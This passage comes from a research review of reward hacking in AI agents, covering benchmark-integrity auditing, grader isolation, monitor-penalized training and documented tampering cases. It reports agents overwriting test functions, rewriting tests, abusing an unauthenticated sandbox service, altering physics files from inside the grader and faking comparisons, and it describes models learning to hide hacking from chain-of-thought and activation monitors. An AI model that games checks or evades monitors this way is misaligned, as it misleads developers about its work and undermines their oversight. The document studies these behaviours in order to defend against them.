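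A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Hidden tests can stay secret while the grading script is writable, and a score file can accurately report the result of a useless test. The software that runs the benchmark can record whether a run met the first six conditions. Someone has to judge whether the tests are adequate, because that depends on what the task means.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the six stages of a run, from setup to the release of logs and feedback, as a small formal model. A model checker, a program that works through every state a model can reach, tests whether a safe configuration can ever violate one of the six structural conditions. It also tests whether a reward can still be earned honestly, because a benchmark that never gave a reward would meet all six conditions trivially. These checks don't show whether a real container behaves as the model assumes,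 and the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues have the same limit.

### Tracing influence before a run

To find open routes before any agent starts, BenchShield uses taint analysis, a method from software security that marks untrusted data and follows it through a program. It works as follows:

1. BenchShield reads the task package and the settings of the benchmark software, and builds a graph. The nodes are files, programs and other components, and the edges are operations that one can perform on another.
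2. It marks four kinds of influence at their sources: control by the agent, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs.
3. It carries these marks along the edges and keeps track of the stage at which each step happens.
4. It reports an exposed route if a mark reaches a place where it should not be, for example if protected information reaches the agent or the agent's control reaches the file that supplies the score.

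In the Lean case, the agent could affect the rebuild that checks the proof through the patch it submitted. This breaks the authority and handoff conditions but not reward provenance, since the real grader still produced the score. The fault was that the handoff did not limit what the patch could contain, so locking the grader's files would not have fixed it.

Some facts are not visible in a package's structure, such as an unlabeled answer in a setup file. Language models therefore read the package too, and can add facts to the graph with evidence for each. They can't delete facts or mark a crossing as safe, so a mistaken model can cause a false alarm but can't hide a route the software has already found.

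On three benchmarks, BenchShield's analysis recovered the complete chain of flaws behind 77–100% of known exploits, depending on the benchmark, compared with 23–94% for BenchJack with the same underlying model. For these figures, a tool succeeded if any of five attempts found the links. BenchShield was less good at naming the exact channel an agent had used, which it did for 43–78% of links, compared with 16–56% for BenchJack. The comparison somewhat favours BenchShield because Zheng and colleagues switched off BenchJack's exploit construction, which it uses to test suspected flaws, and translated its eight classes of flaw into their own conditions.

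Inspecting a task's files cannot reveal an exploit that relies only on something outside them. In one task, an agent had to plan city districts for the game Civilization VI and write the plan to a folder that only the administrator could change. The agent discovered that the service managing its sandbox accepted requests from inside the sandbox without a password, and used it to place its file in the folder. The service does not appear in any of the task's files, and every other benchmark with the same sandbox configuration has the same weakness. The grader rejected the file for another reason, so the agent received no reward.

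### From an exposed route to a used one

An honest agent can finish a task without going near an open route. To establish what a particular run did, BenchShield collects infrastructure-side evidence, meaning records that the benchmark software makes of the run, as opposed to the agent's own transcript. These records cover which files entered grading, which process produced the score, what the grader printed and what the software released afterwards. BenchShield compares the events in order with its model of a run and gives one of four verdicts:

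- *Checked*: the run met every condition that applied to it, as far as the required evidence shows.
- *Vector exposed*: the task has an open route, but nothing indicates that the agent used it.
- *Agent violation*: the evidence shows that the agent used a forbidden route or tried to.
- *Inconclusive*: evidence is missing or contradictory, or an event occurred that the software doesn't recognize.

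A developer has reason to repair a task that has an exposed route and to withhold the reward from a run that commits a violation. A monitor that treated exposed routes as violations would penalize honest runs for faults in the task. A failed attempt still counts as a violation, so the Civilization agent's run is classed as one despite its score of 0.

Some violations leave no suspicious action in the record. One task asked for a program that makes a two-legged robot walk, jump and run in a physics simulation. The agent wrote only the program it was asked to write. But when the grader ran that program, the program opened the file that describes the robot, set the masses to almost nothing and removed the damping from the joints, after which nearly any movement would pass. Because the change happened in the grader's process, a log of file writes would attribute it to the grader instead of the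 agent. BenchShield caught this because a language model read the submitted program and its drafts. Six such auditors examine each run, each with a different part of the evidence, and their findings can add to the structural record but can't alter it.

The evidence is less independent of the agent than the name suggests. The agent's commands run inside the container, where the recording software can't observe them directly, so BenchShield reconstructs them from the agent's stream of tool calls. If it cannot interpret a command, it does not give a clean verdict, but it misses some kinds of network connection entirely.

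### Why 69% is not a base rate

Zheng and colleagues also built a collection of human-labeled runs. They started with more than 31,000 public runs on the benchmarks SkillsBench and ClawsBench, together with public checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3. They selected 456 runs with complete records, which three annotators reviewed. Of these, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking, in 419 separate episodes.

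The 69% reflects how the researchers selected runs. They wanted exploits to study, and they deliberately included some from agents that had been asked to cheat. Of the hacking runs in the collection, 62 came from a pool of 31,482 SkillsBench and ClawsBench runs. If those were the only hacking runs in that pool, the rate there would be 0.2%. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody labeled the other runs, but it can't be estimated from the collection.

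Other audits show how much the hacking rate depends on the tasks and on what the auditors count. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a developer's report on a 35-billion-parameter model, describes an audit of 4,352 runs that confirmed four hacks, all on the same task. The developer had already isolated the workspaces and restricted the tools.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 runs, all of which had passed. They count a pass as unearned if the agent did not really solve the task, and as a violation if the run also shows a concrete trick, the intention to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, they compared models on tasks that every model in a given comparison had passed. The share of these tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for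 Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Many violations involved a reference solution in the repository's history.

The runs came from set-ups that differed in network access and in how much of the history the agent could reach, so the newer models may have cheated less only because they had fewer chances. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the reported rates for the same developers' models were far lower, between about 1% and 13%. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has called on evaluators to standardize how they find and prevent cheating. Without common methods, these percentages can't be ranked against one another.

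The collection from Zheng and colleagues is more informative about how agents cheat. The typical first attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the first success at 76%, after much legitimate work, so a monitor that reads only the start of a transcript would miss most of the cheating. Many exploits broke several conditions in turn. An agent would first gain control of something used in grading, then use it to forge the score or to cause a failure that counted as a pass.

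### What each isolation measure removes

Benchmark designers usually combine several isolation measures, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Zheng and colleagues assessed six measures separately, asking for each of the 419 episodes whether that measure alone would have made the agent's route impossible. A task counts as cleared on a condition only if the measure blocks every recorded episode that broke that condition.

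| Measure, used alone | Share of exposed tasks it clears |
|---|---|
| Separate grading environment | 82–95% on each of observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of the above effect on observation |
| Running the agent as an unprivileged user | About half on observation and authority |
| Making task files read-only | A third on authority |
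| Blocking outgoing network traffic | 2% |
| Restricting system calls and privileges | 2% |

None of the measures fixed the failure-handling or adequacy problems in any task. Both kinds of problem depend on how the grader scores a result, and moving the grader to another machine doesn't change that. For example, a grader that counts a crash as a pass will still do so in a separate container.

A separate environment was also the only measure that cleared tasks on handoff, reward provenance, or release and reset. It did not stop agents from finding answers on the public web, reaching protected records in a service they had to query for the task, or hiding attacks inside the deliverable. Read-only files gave limited protection because agents could still alter the programs and libraries around those files, or have a running service write to them.

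The figure for network blocking is only 2% because most exploits in this collection happened to be local. Developers still have reason to block the network, since agents in one of Zarov and colleagues' training environments often downloaded the fix. How much a measure helps depends on which routes the other measures have already closed and on whether the answers are online.

### Attacking again after the repair

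Zheng and colleagues based these percentages on which recorded exploits a measure would have stopped, but they did not rerun the agents with the measure in place. An agent blocked from one exploit may try another, so the reduction in actual cheating could be smaller.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* comes closest to running the missing test. New agents attacked three versions of each task: the original, one with the grader moved to a separate sandbox, and one that had gone through up to 15 rounds of the attack-and-repair process described earlier. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

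| What the attacker knew | Original task | Separate grader | Separate grader and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation cut the success of uninformed attacks by a little more than half. This reduction is well below 82–95%, though the tasks differ and attacks here can also succeed because of weak tests. Separation alone did almost nothing to stop an attacker who had the grader's code. After separation, knowing about documented exploits made the agent less successful at attacking, probably because it tried routes that no longer existed. Honest agents performed almost as well as before, with Opus 5 succeeding in 93.1% of attempts on the original tasks and 91.2% on the final ones.

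The benefit varied by type of task. On KernelBench, where agents write faster programs for graphics processors, separation reduced uninformed attacks from 93.1% to 3.1%. On SETA's automatically generated tasks, it reduced them only from 90.1% to 62.8%.

One Terminal-Bench task, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why agents keep succeeding. Even after the grader was moved to a fresh container, it still received the agent's whole project folder, including tests the agent had rewritten. The repairer then let in only the file with the fix and gave the grader its own tests. The attacker responded by disabling the function those tests used to compare results. When the repairer wrote a new comparison function, the attacker's code found and overwrote that too. Later attacks made up answers for the specific test cases, skipped tests and ended the program early. Even with the grader's code,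 Opus 5 failed in all three attempts against the final version. It succeeded in all three against a version that had been repaired only once, based on attacks collected beforehand.

Luo and colleagues had the same problem with leakage. When they replayed a recorded exploit against a patched task, the exploit failed, but the protected answer was still available by another path. They now accept a repair only after new agents have attempted the task and judges have reviewed the new passing runs by the original standard. In their three case studies, no agent reached the protected material after the final patch.

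As with Xiaomi's hack agent, a model in training may still find routes that these attackers missed.

### Evidence from outside the transcript

Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield's verdicts on 60 tasks where inspecting the package was not enough to determine what the agent had done. They planned three runs for each task: the reference solution, an honest run on a task with an open route, and a replay of a recorded exploit. Of the 180 cases, 144 could run.

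| Kind of run | Cases | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run, open route | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield gave a verdict in 126 cases (87.5%) and was right in 121 of those (96%). If inconclusive results count as misses, its accuracy is 84%. It did not pass any exploit as checked. The three honest runs that received a violation verdict matter most for training, because a developer acting on those verdicts would penalize honest work. The reference solutions are easy cases, and the agents in the honest runs received guidance to keep them on the honest route. Ordinary honest agents stray from that route more and may trigger more false alarms.

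The transcript-only detector from the previous section was 36% accurate, far worse than similar judges elsewhere. If too little information in the transcripts were the only problem, the detector should have scored around 50%. It flagged honest runs more often than hacking ones, so something else must have skewed its results.

The labels may be part of the explanation. The annotators had the grader's code, outcome records and container files, and often relied on them when labelling. Zheng and colleagues also found that benchmarks differ on whether a failed attempt, a minor rule breach or an honest solution after an abandoned exploit counts as hacking. A model without those definitions could read a transcript correctly and still mislabel it. Selection probably contributed too, since the collection favours runs that require a judgement call, including honest ones that look suspicious, and the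 detector had to answer yes or no for each.

Judges in other tests had easier material. In *Terminal Wrench*, GPT-5.4 ranked hacks above honest runs with an AUC of 0.97. But only the hacking agents had been told to cheat, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that their reasoning still refers to that instruction, so the judge could do well by noticing the references. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the agents' commentary and left only commands and their results, the AUC fell to 0.92. The share of hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 44%, a much larger drop than the change in AUC suggests.

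The judges in Luo and colleagues' audit also received the submission, the grader's output and the results of an automatic search for suspicious commands. Two annotators labeled 39 runs and agreed on 31. The judges matched the human label in all 31, but they would have been most likely to err on the eight where the annotators disagreed.

The gap between 96% and 36% overstates what infrastructure-side evidence adds. BenchShield and the transcript detector worked on different sets of runs. BenchShield also had its own definitions built in, could decline to answer, and used language models as well. A fairer test would give the same model the same runs and definitions, with and without the infrastructure's records.

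### Cost

BenchShield's structural check takes under two minutes per run and doesn't call a language model. It works on stored records, so a developer can repeat it on old runs after improving the rules. With the language-model auditors, a case costs $5–10.

Xiaomi's training runs use about 25,000 rollouts per step. At that scale, the full audit would cost at least $125,000 per step, while the structural check would take at most about 830 hours of machine time, spread over many machines. A developer could therefore run the structural check on every rollout and send only a sample to the auditors. But the structural check alone can't judge adequacy, and shortcuts involving adequacy were among the most common on Terminal-Bench 3. Without the auditors' findings, the robot program would have received an inconclusive verdict, as would an honest run on a malformed task.

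BenchShield runs only on tasks in the format of BenchFlow, the benchmark software it extends, so developers with environments in other formats have to convert them first.

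## Experiments that train models under a monitor

A monitor's verdicts during training change the reward and therefore which behaviour the model repeats, whereas verdicts used only to inspect finished runs don't affect the model. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of every 100 tampering rollouts in the calendar task, and the developer sets their reward to 0. The other ten still get a reward of 1. The update makes those ten more likely, along with whatever distinguishes them from the 90, so the next batch of tampering will look more like the cases the monitor missed. After many updates, the same monitor's recall may be far below 90%, even if the model doesn't know that a monitor exists.

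The tampering detector in REALab lost more than half of its recall in this way. That experiment used a small agent in a simulated world, but researchers have since seen similar effects in language models.

### From reasoning to activations

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to monitor another model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. When they penalized reward hacking that the monitor found there, the model could keep hacking without revealing it in its reasoning.

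Later work extended the result to other monitors. *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training against a monitor can obfuscate a model's chain of thought even if the monitor sees only the model's output. Two other studies used monitors that read a model's internal activity. In *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025), the monitor's verdict made up most of the reward, while in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), training optimized directly against the monitor. In both, the models' internal activity changed so that the monitor no longer detected the behaviour.

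These are harsh conditions. A developer would more likely keep the ordinary task reward and subtract a penalty from the reward of flagged rollouts. Wong, Engels and Nanda test this setup in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

### A coding task with a loophole

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. A solution earns 0.5 if it compiles and another 3.0 if it passes all the tests. The problem statement mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's code defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the grader's version, so the model can earn the full 3.5 without solving the problem. Isolating the grader would close this loophole, but the researchers left it open so they could study monitors.

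Each experiment used ten seeds, which put the training problems in ten different random orders. Repetition matters because hacking starts early in some runs and late or never in others. Each run lasted 400 updates, with 16 attempts at each of 16 problems per update. A run counts as hacking if hacks outnumber correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions falls below half its starting level. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in hacking. The study took 670 training runs at 8–12 GPU-hours each, which explains why the model is small.

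One of the two monitors was an activation probe. When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations from one layer and estimates whether, for example, the model is being deceptive. Researchers train the probe on labeled examples without changing the model. Running the probe takes little extra compute, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

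Wong and colleagues trained their main probe on examples of deception unrelated to these coding problems, since a developer often has no examples of a hack before it appears. They set the probe's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on the deception data. On coding answers, that threshold caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of honest answers. A threshold meant to give a 10% false-positive rate caught 88% of hacks but flagged almost 40% of honest answers. A false-positive rate measured on one kind of text can therefore be badly wrong for another.

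The other monitor was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model used as a judge. It received a description of how the grader works that didn't mention the loophole, and it scored each answer from 0 to 10. Before training, it caught 67% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of honest answers. Qwen3-4B produced no chain of thought in these experiments, so for each answer the judge received only the problem and the answer itself.

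For each monitor, the researchers first subtracted 3.0 from the reward of every rollout it flagged. Most runs still ended in hacking. Models trained under the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained under the probe solved slightly fewer.

### Why accuracy before training predicts little

To find out how much the monitors' accuracy mattered, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct label for every rollout and flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Because the mistakes are random, the model can't learn to exploit them. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved the model's ability to solve problems at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher accuracy.

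The expected rewards explain part of this. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 3.5 and loses 3.0 nine times out of ten. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling, succeeds about 35% of the time at the point when hacking usually breaks out, and gets a mistaken penalty one time in ten:

$$\text{hack: } 3.5-0.9\times 3.0=0.8 \qquad\qquad \text{try: } 0.5+0.35\times 3.0-0.1\times 3.0=1.25$$

Honest work earns more reward, as the deterrence inequality requires. The same calculation with the real monitors' error rates before training favors hacking. Under the judge, a hack earns about 1.5 and an honest attempt about 1.45. Under the probe, a hack earns about 2.0 and an honest attempt about 1.25. Hacking would therefore have earned more even if the model had never learned to evade the monitors, because neither caught enough hacks.

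But expected reward can't be the whole explanation. Under the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy, a hack earns 1.4 and an honest attempt only 0.65, a much stronger incentive to hack than under the judge. Yet this monitor did at least as well as the judge, probably because a real monitor's mistakes follow patterns, so training can find the kinds of hack it tends to miss.

A comparison of four judges supports this. All four were 85% to 92% accurate before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B started at similar accuracies (85.2% and 85.7%), but models trained under GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained under Qwen. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen but hurt GLM.

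Switching judges after training does not reliably reveal evasion. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43% in three of the runs that used it. The other three judges, which had no part in those runs, became 30–34% less accurate on the same rollouts. Language models apparently share many weaknesses, so a model that learns to evade one judge also evades others to a large extent.

### What a falling probe score means

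Researchers can use a probe to measure directly whether training has changed a model's internal activity. They give the same text to the original and trained models and compare the probe's scores, which run from 0 to 1. A lower score for the trained model means that it represents the text differently. Wong and colleagues call this change representation drift.

Under the main probe, the average drift was −0.24. It began only after hacking had become common, so the model must first have relied on hacks that the probe would have missed even without drift. The drift was largest at the layer the probe read, smaller at a nearby earlier layer, and absent near the start of the network.

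A probe trained on hacks from this same coding task did better when the researchers repeated the three unmonitored runs that had supplied its examples, this time using the probe as a penalty. The repeated runs showed no outbreak of hacking and no drift. On seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the average drift was −0.32, at least as large as under the main probe. A developer rarely has the resources to complete a large training run, build a probe from its hacks and repeat the run.

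Drift can happen even when the model isn't hacking. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never started hacking, but the probe initially flagged about 60% of its rollouts. Drift gradually removed these false alarms, which made the probe more accurate on the rollouts the model was producing.

One of the researchers behind *The Obfuscation Atlas* disputes that such models learn to fool the probe, arguing that a model trained on rewarded hacks stops representing hacking as deceptive, so a deception probe has less to detect. The researcher gave the models a 20-point quiz on whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable. The original model scored 6, a model that learned to hack without a probe scored 10, and one trained under a probe penalty scored 14. The model that learned to hack without a probe also had a drift of −0.17.

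The same researcher then trained the original model to imitate hacks from the probe runs, without any reward or probe. Imitation alone produced a drift of −0.27 and a quiz score of 12. The model trained under the penalty had a drift of −0.25.

These informal checks show that drift can come from learning to hack, without pressure from a probe. The penalty still matters, since both the drift and the quiz score were higher with it. The researcher suggests that the penalty changes which hacks the model learns, and that imitating those hacks changes its view of hacking more. Either way, the probe becomes less useful during training. But if the objection is right, hiding the probe from the training process wouldn't be enough to keep it working, because learning the rewarded hacks would still make it less effective.

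### Penalizing and screening

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's threshold and the way its score entered the reward. For each setting, they measured the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 updates. Models hacked less in runs where the penalty was relatively larger, with a correlation of −0.65. They also drifted more in those runs, but that correlation was much weaker, with a magnitude of 0.24.

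The model kept hacking despite small or rare penalties, and it did not need to evade the monitor. The largest penalties were proportional to the probe's score, up to twice the reward for a correct solution. With these penalties, the monitor affected the reward more than the task did, and 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers that the probe did not flag.

Screening puts less pressure on the model than a penalty does, and screening with probes eliminated drift. The model still started hacking in some runs, because it could learn hacks that the probe had never recognized. Screening with judges had no benefit.

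Screening can fail even with perfect labels. When the researchers removed every successful hack from the updates, four of ten runs still ended in hacking. They counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test function and failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the function but solved the problem stayed in the updates and earned the full reward, so training kept reinforcing the replacement. *hacktrace* found a similar problem when its detectors learned from successful hacks alone. Developers who screen should remove attempted hacks as well as successful ones.

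An earlier version of this experiment, with three seeds and half as many updates, gave a more favourable result. Perfect screening left 0.9% hacking, and a perfect penalty left almost none. The shorter training may explain part of the difference, but chance could also explain it, since three runs will all succeed about one time in five if 40% of runs fail. With a simulated monitor of 90% accuracy, the average hacking rate was 15%, because hacking had become frequent in one of the three runs.

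*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by the same researchers, compares interventions on flagged rollouts with inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that presents hacking as acceptable and removes it afterwards. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The paper also warns about imperfect monitors and variation between runs. It uses the same model and coding loophole as the later work, so it doesn't independently confirm those results.

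### When honest reward is scarce

A model has less to gain from hacking if it can often succeed honestly. Wong and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the hard problems with easier ones, which raised the initial success rate from 20% to 49%. Without any monitor, 60% of runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the original problems. With ten runs in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Hacking also appeared 70 updates later on average, and the evidence for this delay is stronger. The researchers continued the runs with easier problems for another 400 updates and saw little change, which suggests that easier problems do more than delay hacking.

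Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found a related pattern in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on a similar LeetCode task. At first, the models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still rejected their faulty solutions. After about ten updates, they mostly returned to honest attempts. These seldom succeeded, and after about 25 updates the models went back to rewriting tests, this time successfully. A developer who watched only the first 20 updates would have seen hacking decline and might have concluded that no fix was needed.

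Wu and Tang tested whether the shortage of honest reward caused the return to hacking by limiting how many correct solutions could count in each update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking returned. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, but the weaker Llama model did.

The researchers also compared several defences. One was a penalty from a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Another used the model's activations, but no labeled examples of hacking. For this defence, the researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences, most of them unrelated to code, in which one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in activations between the two sentences across all pairs to get a direction in activation space. A rollout whose activations lay unusually far along this direction lost part of its reward.

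The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they could rewrite the tests, and how many problems they solved when they could not.

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests writable, no defence | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Tests writable, judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
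| Tests writable, activation-based penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests not writable during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Both penalties removed most of the hacking, and the activation-based one worked somewhat better. But ordinary isolation, shown in the last row, did better than both on every measure. The isolated models had never been able to gain from rewriting tests, and they rarely rewrote them when the researchers later gave them access. Wu and Tang say that restricting a model's permissions on the tests is generally simpler than their method. A penalty is more useful against hacking routes that a developer can't close or doesn't know about, but this experiment had only one route, and it was easy to close.

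### Carrying the lessons to other tasks

Wong and colleagues used what they had learned to redesign their monitors for two tasks in which the model exploits a flawed reward without touching the grader. They lowered the thresholds to raise recall, made the training problems easier, chose stronger judges, and used probes only for screening.

In one task, the model answers medical questions and gets partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The redesigned probe and judge each reduced such answers by more than 20 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other task, the model writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing facts. The redesigned judge lowered the share of biographies with invented facts by 86 percentage points, but the redesigned probe lowered it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the invented facts in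 its training data, but only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during reinforcement learning.

The redesigned medical probe had high recall, but it also flagged 48% of the honest answers in the test data. Screening only discards those answers, but the developer still pays to generate them. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed hacking without some loss of performance.

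### Qwen's behaviour monitor

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, reports results on a more realistic task. Agents repair real software repositories over many steps, and a monitor examines the whole rollout.

In the team's review of its hardened environments, rollouts with tampering passed less often than average, while those that retrieved a ready-made solution passed more often. Among milder behaviours, the model tailored its work to the visible tests in 30% of rollouts and searched the repository's history in 21%, and both groups passed less often than average. It looked up an external fix in 7%, and those rollouts passed slightly more often than average. All of these correlations are weak, between −0.11 and +0.05. The team regarded leakage as the harder problem and aimed its monitor mainly at that.

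The monitor works from a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original code change or opening a page that shows it. For each pattern, the list gives the evidence to look for, the risk and the response. If a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the team penalizes individual tokens. The formula from Kim and colleagues would instead give every token in the rollout the same A. In principle, penalizing individual tokens can discourage the lookup without discouraging the honest debugging around it.

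The list also changes during training. At regular intervals, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts in recent rollouts, prioritizing rollouts that passed or set off the monitor. The team adds recurring shortcuts to the list before training continues. The model therefore adapts to a monitor that is being updated, unlike the fixed monitors in the LeetCode experiments.

The table gives average results on three versions of the SWE-bench benchmark. The totals are sums of the two rows above them.

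| Share of rollouts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Flagged, whether or not it passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The model trained with the monitor passed fewer tasks overall, but far more of its passes were free of known shortcuts. In the run without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of unflagged passes fell sharply, so a developer who tracked only the pass rate would have missed the decline.

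In its introduction, *The Verification Horizon* credits these gains to both the monitor and a filter that removes badly specified tasks. But the table compares training with and without the monitor, so if both runs used the same training tasks, the whole difference is due to the monitor, not the filter. The team tested the filter separately on a different version of the model, where it improved results on two of the three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

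A more serious limitation is that the team's own monitor does the flagging, so any shortcuts the model learned that were not on the list would count as clean passes. The reviewing agent makes this less likely because it also reads passing rollouts that the monitor did not flag, but its findings are not an independent count. The 0.56% is therefore the rate of successful hacking that the monitor could still recognize, and the true rate may be higher.

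### Tampering the monitor misses

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such a count can be. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the function that tests it, so it can tamper with the test. The researchers knew of three ways to cheat and built a monitor that always catches one and never catches the other two.

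With a penalty on flagged rollouts, the model stopped using the method the monitor could detect but cheated by another method in about 26% of rollouts. The monitor flagged no hacking. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

Their alternative, gradient routing, leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parameters a rollout may change:

1. The researchers freeze the original model and attach two small sets of new parameters, one to keep and one to delete later.
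2. During training, the model uses both sets. Unflagged rollouts update both, while flagged rollouts update only the set that will be deleted.
3. At intervals, the model practises with only the permanent set, on tasks that don't allow hacking.
4. After training, the researchers delete the other set.

A flagged hack still receives its full reward, so training doesn't push the model toward hacks the monitor can't see. Before the deletion, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of rollouts, and the undetectable ones never became common. After the deletion, hacking of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers let every rollout update both sets and then deleted one, the model still hacked in about 22% of rollouts, so most of the reduction came from the routing.

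They found the same pattern in six toy tasks with a much smaller model. Penalties and screening both produced models that hacked almost exclusively in ways the monitor missed. Gradient routing reduced hacking more than any other method they tried, though it often lowered task performance somewhat. Useful skills may end up in the parameters that the researchers delete. A model may also hack so consistently during training that it produces no honest rollouts to learn from.

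To test the method on a larger model, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded runs from *Terminal Wrench*, half of which contained hacking. They labeled only a fifth of the hacking runs. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 new tasks, while a model trained only on honest runs cheated on about 30%. Without the prompt, most methods had low hacking rates, and the experiment could not clearly separate them. It also used only one training run per method.

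No one has yet tested the method under the conditions of a large training run. Its reinforcement learning experiments used simple rule-based monitors and tasks that the model completes in a single answer. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where penalties lead to evasion, so their results don't show how often penalties have this effect on other tasks. Because the model keeps hacking throughout training, a developer would need a sandbox that can contain it. An agent that can reach other systems could do real damage before anyone deletes the parameters responsible for the hacking.

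### What a model learns from rewarded tampering

Rewarding a model for tampering can also change how it behaves on other tasks. Denison and colleagues found that models can generalize from simple hacks to more complex ones. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding environments from Anthropic's own training, where it learned to hack the reward. The model then also acted deceptively and tried to sabotage research in other situations.

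Preventing hacking during training was one of the measures that reduced this spread, so a penalty that actually stops the hacking can protect more than the coding task. Inoculation prompting also reduced the spread, even when the model still learned to hack. This suggests that the harm depends partly on whether the model has learned to treat hacking as forbidden. If so, a penalty that misses some hacks could be harmful, because the model learns that hacking is forbidden but is still rewarded for the hacks that are missed. None of the experiments above tested this directly.

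*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), a later study from Anthropic, found a narrower effect. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable environments they could find, and it readily cheated on graded tasks. But in tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or graders, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and resisted attempts to persuade it to escape onto the internet.

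The researchers could get the model to do things it had otherwise refused only when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. A model like this one could therefore pass a safety test that doesn't look graded, but might comply with the same request once it expects a score.

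## Tampering and failed isolation in real training and evaluation

The LeetCode experiments left a loophole open on purpose, but developers and outside evaluators have also caught models tampering in runs where nobody had planned for it. Most documented cases come from evaluations, where the score does not change the model. METR still treats this cheating as evidence about training, since the model probably learned it in similar environments that rewarded it.

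### Scoring code the model can see

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is an early collection of such cases, mostly involving OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, returned it, and kept the grader from measuring the real running time. In another task, o3 changed how the software compares two values so that the grader's comparison always succeeded. In a third, it replaced the function that evaluates solutions with one that always reports success. In all three, the model's code ran in the same process as the grader, where file permissions offer little protection.

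An early version of o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, METR found hacking in every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent replication, also found it in all ten of its runs.

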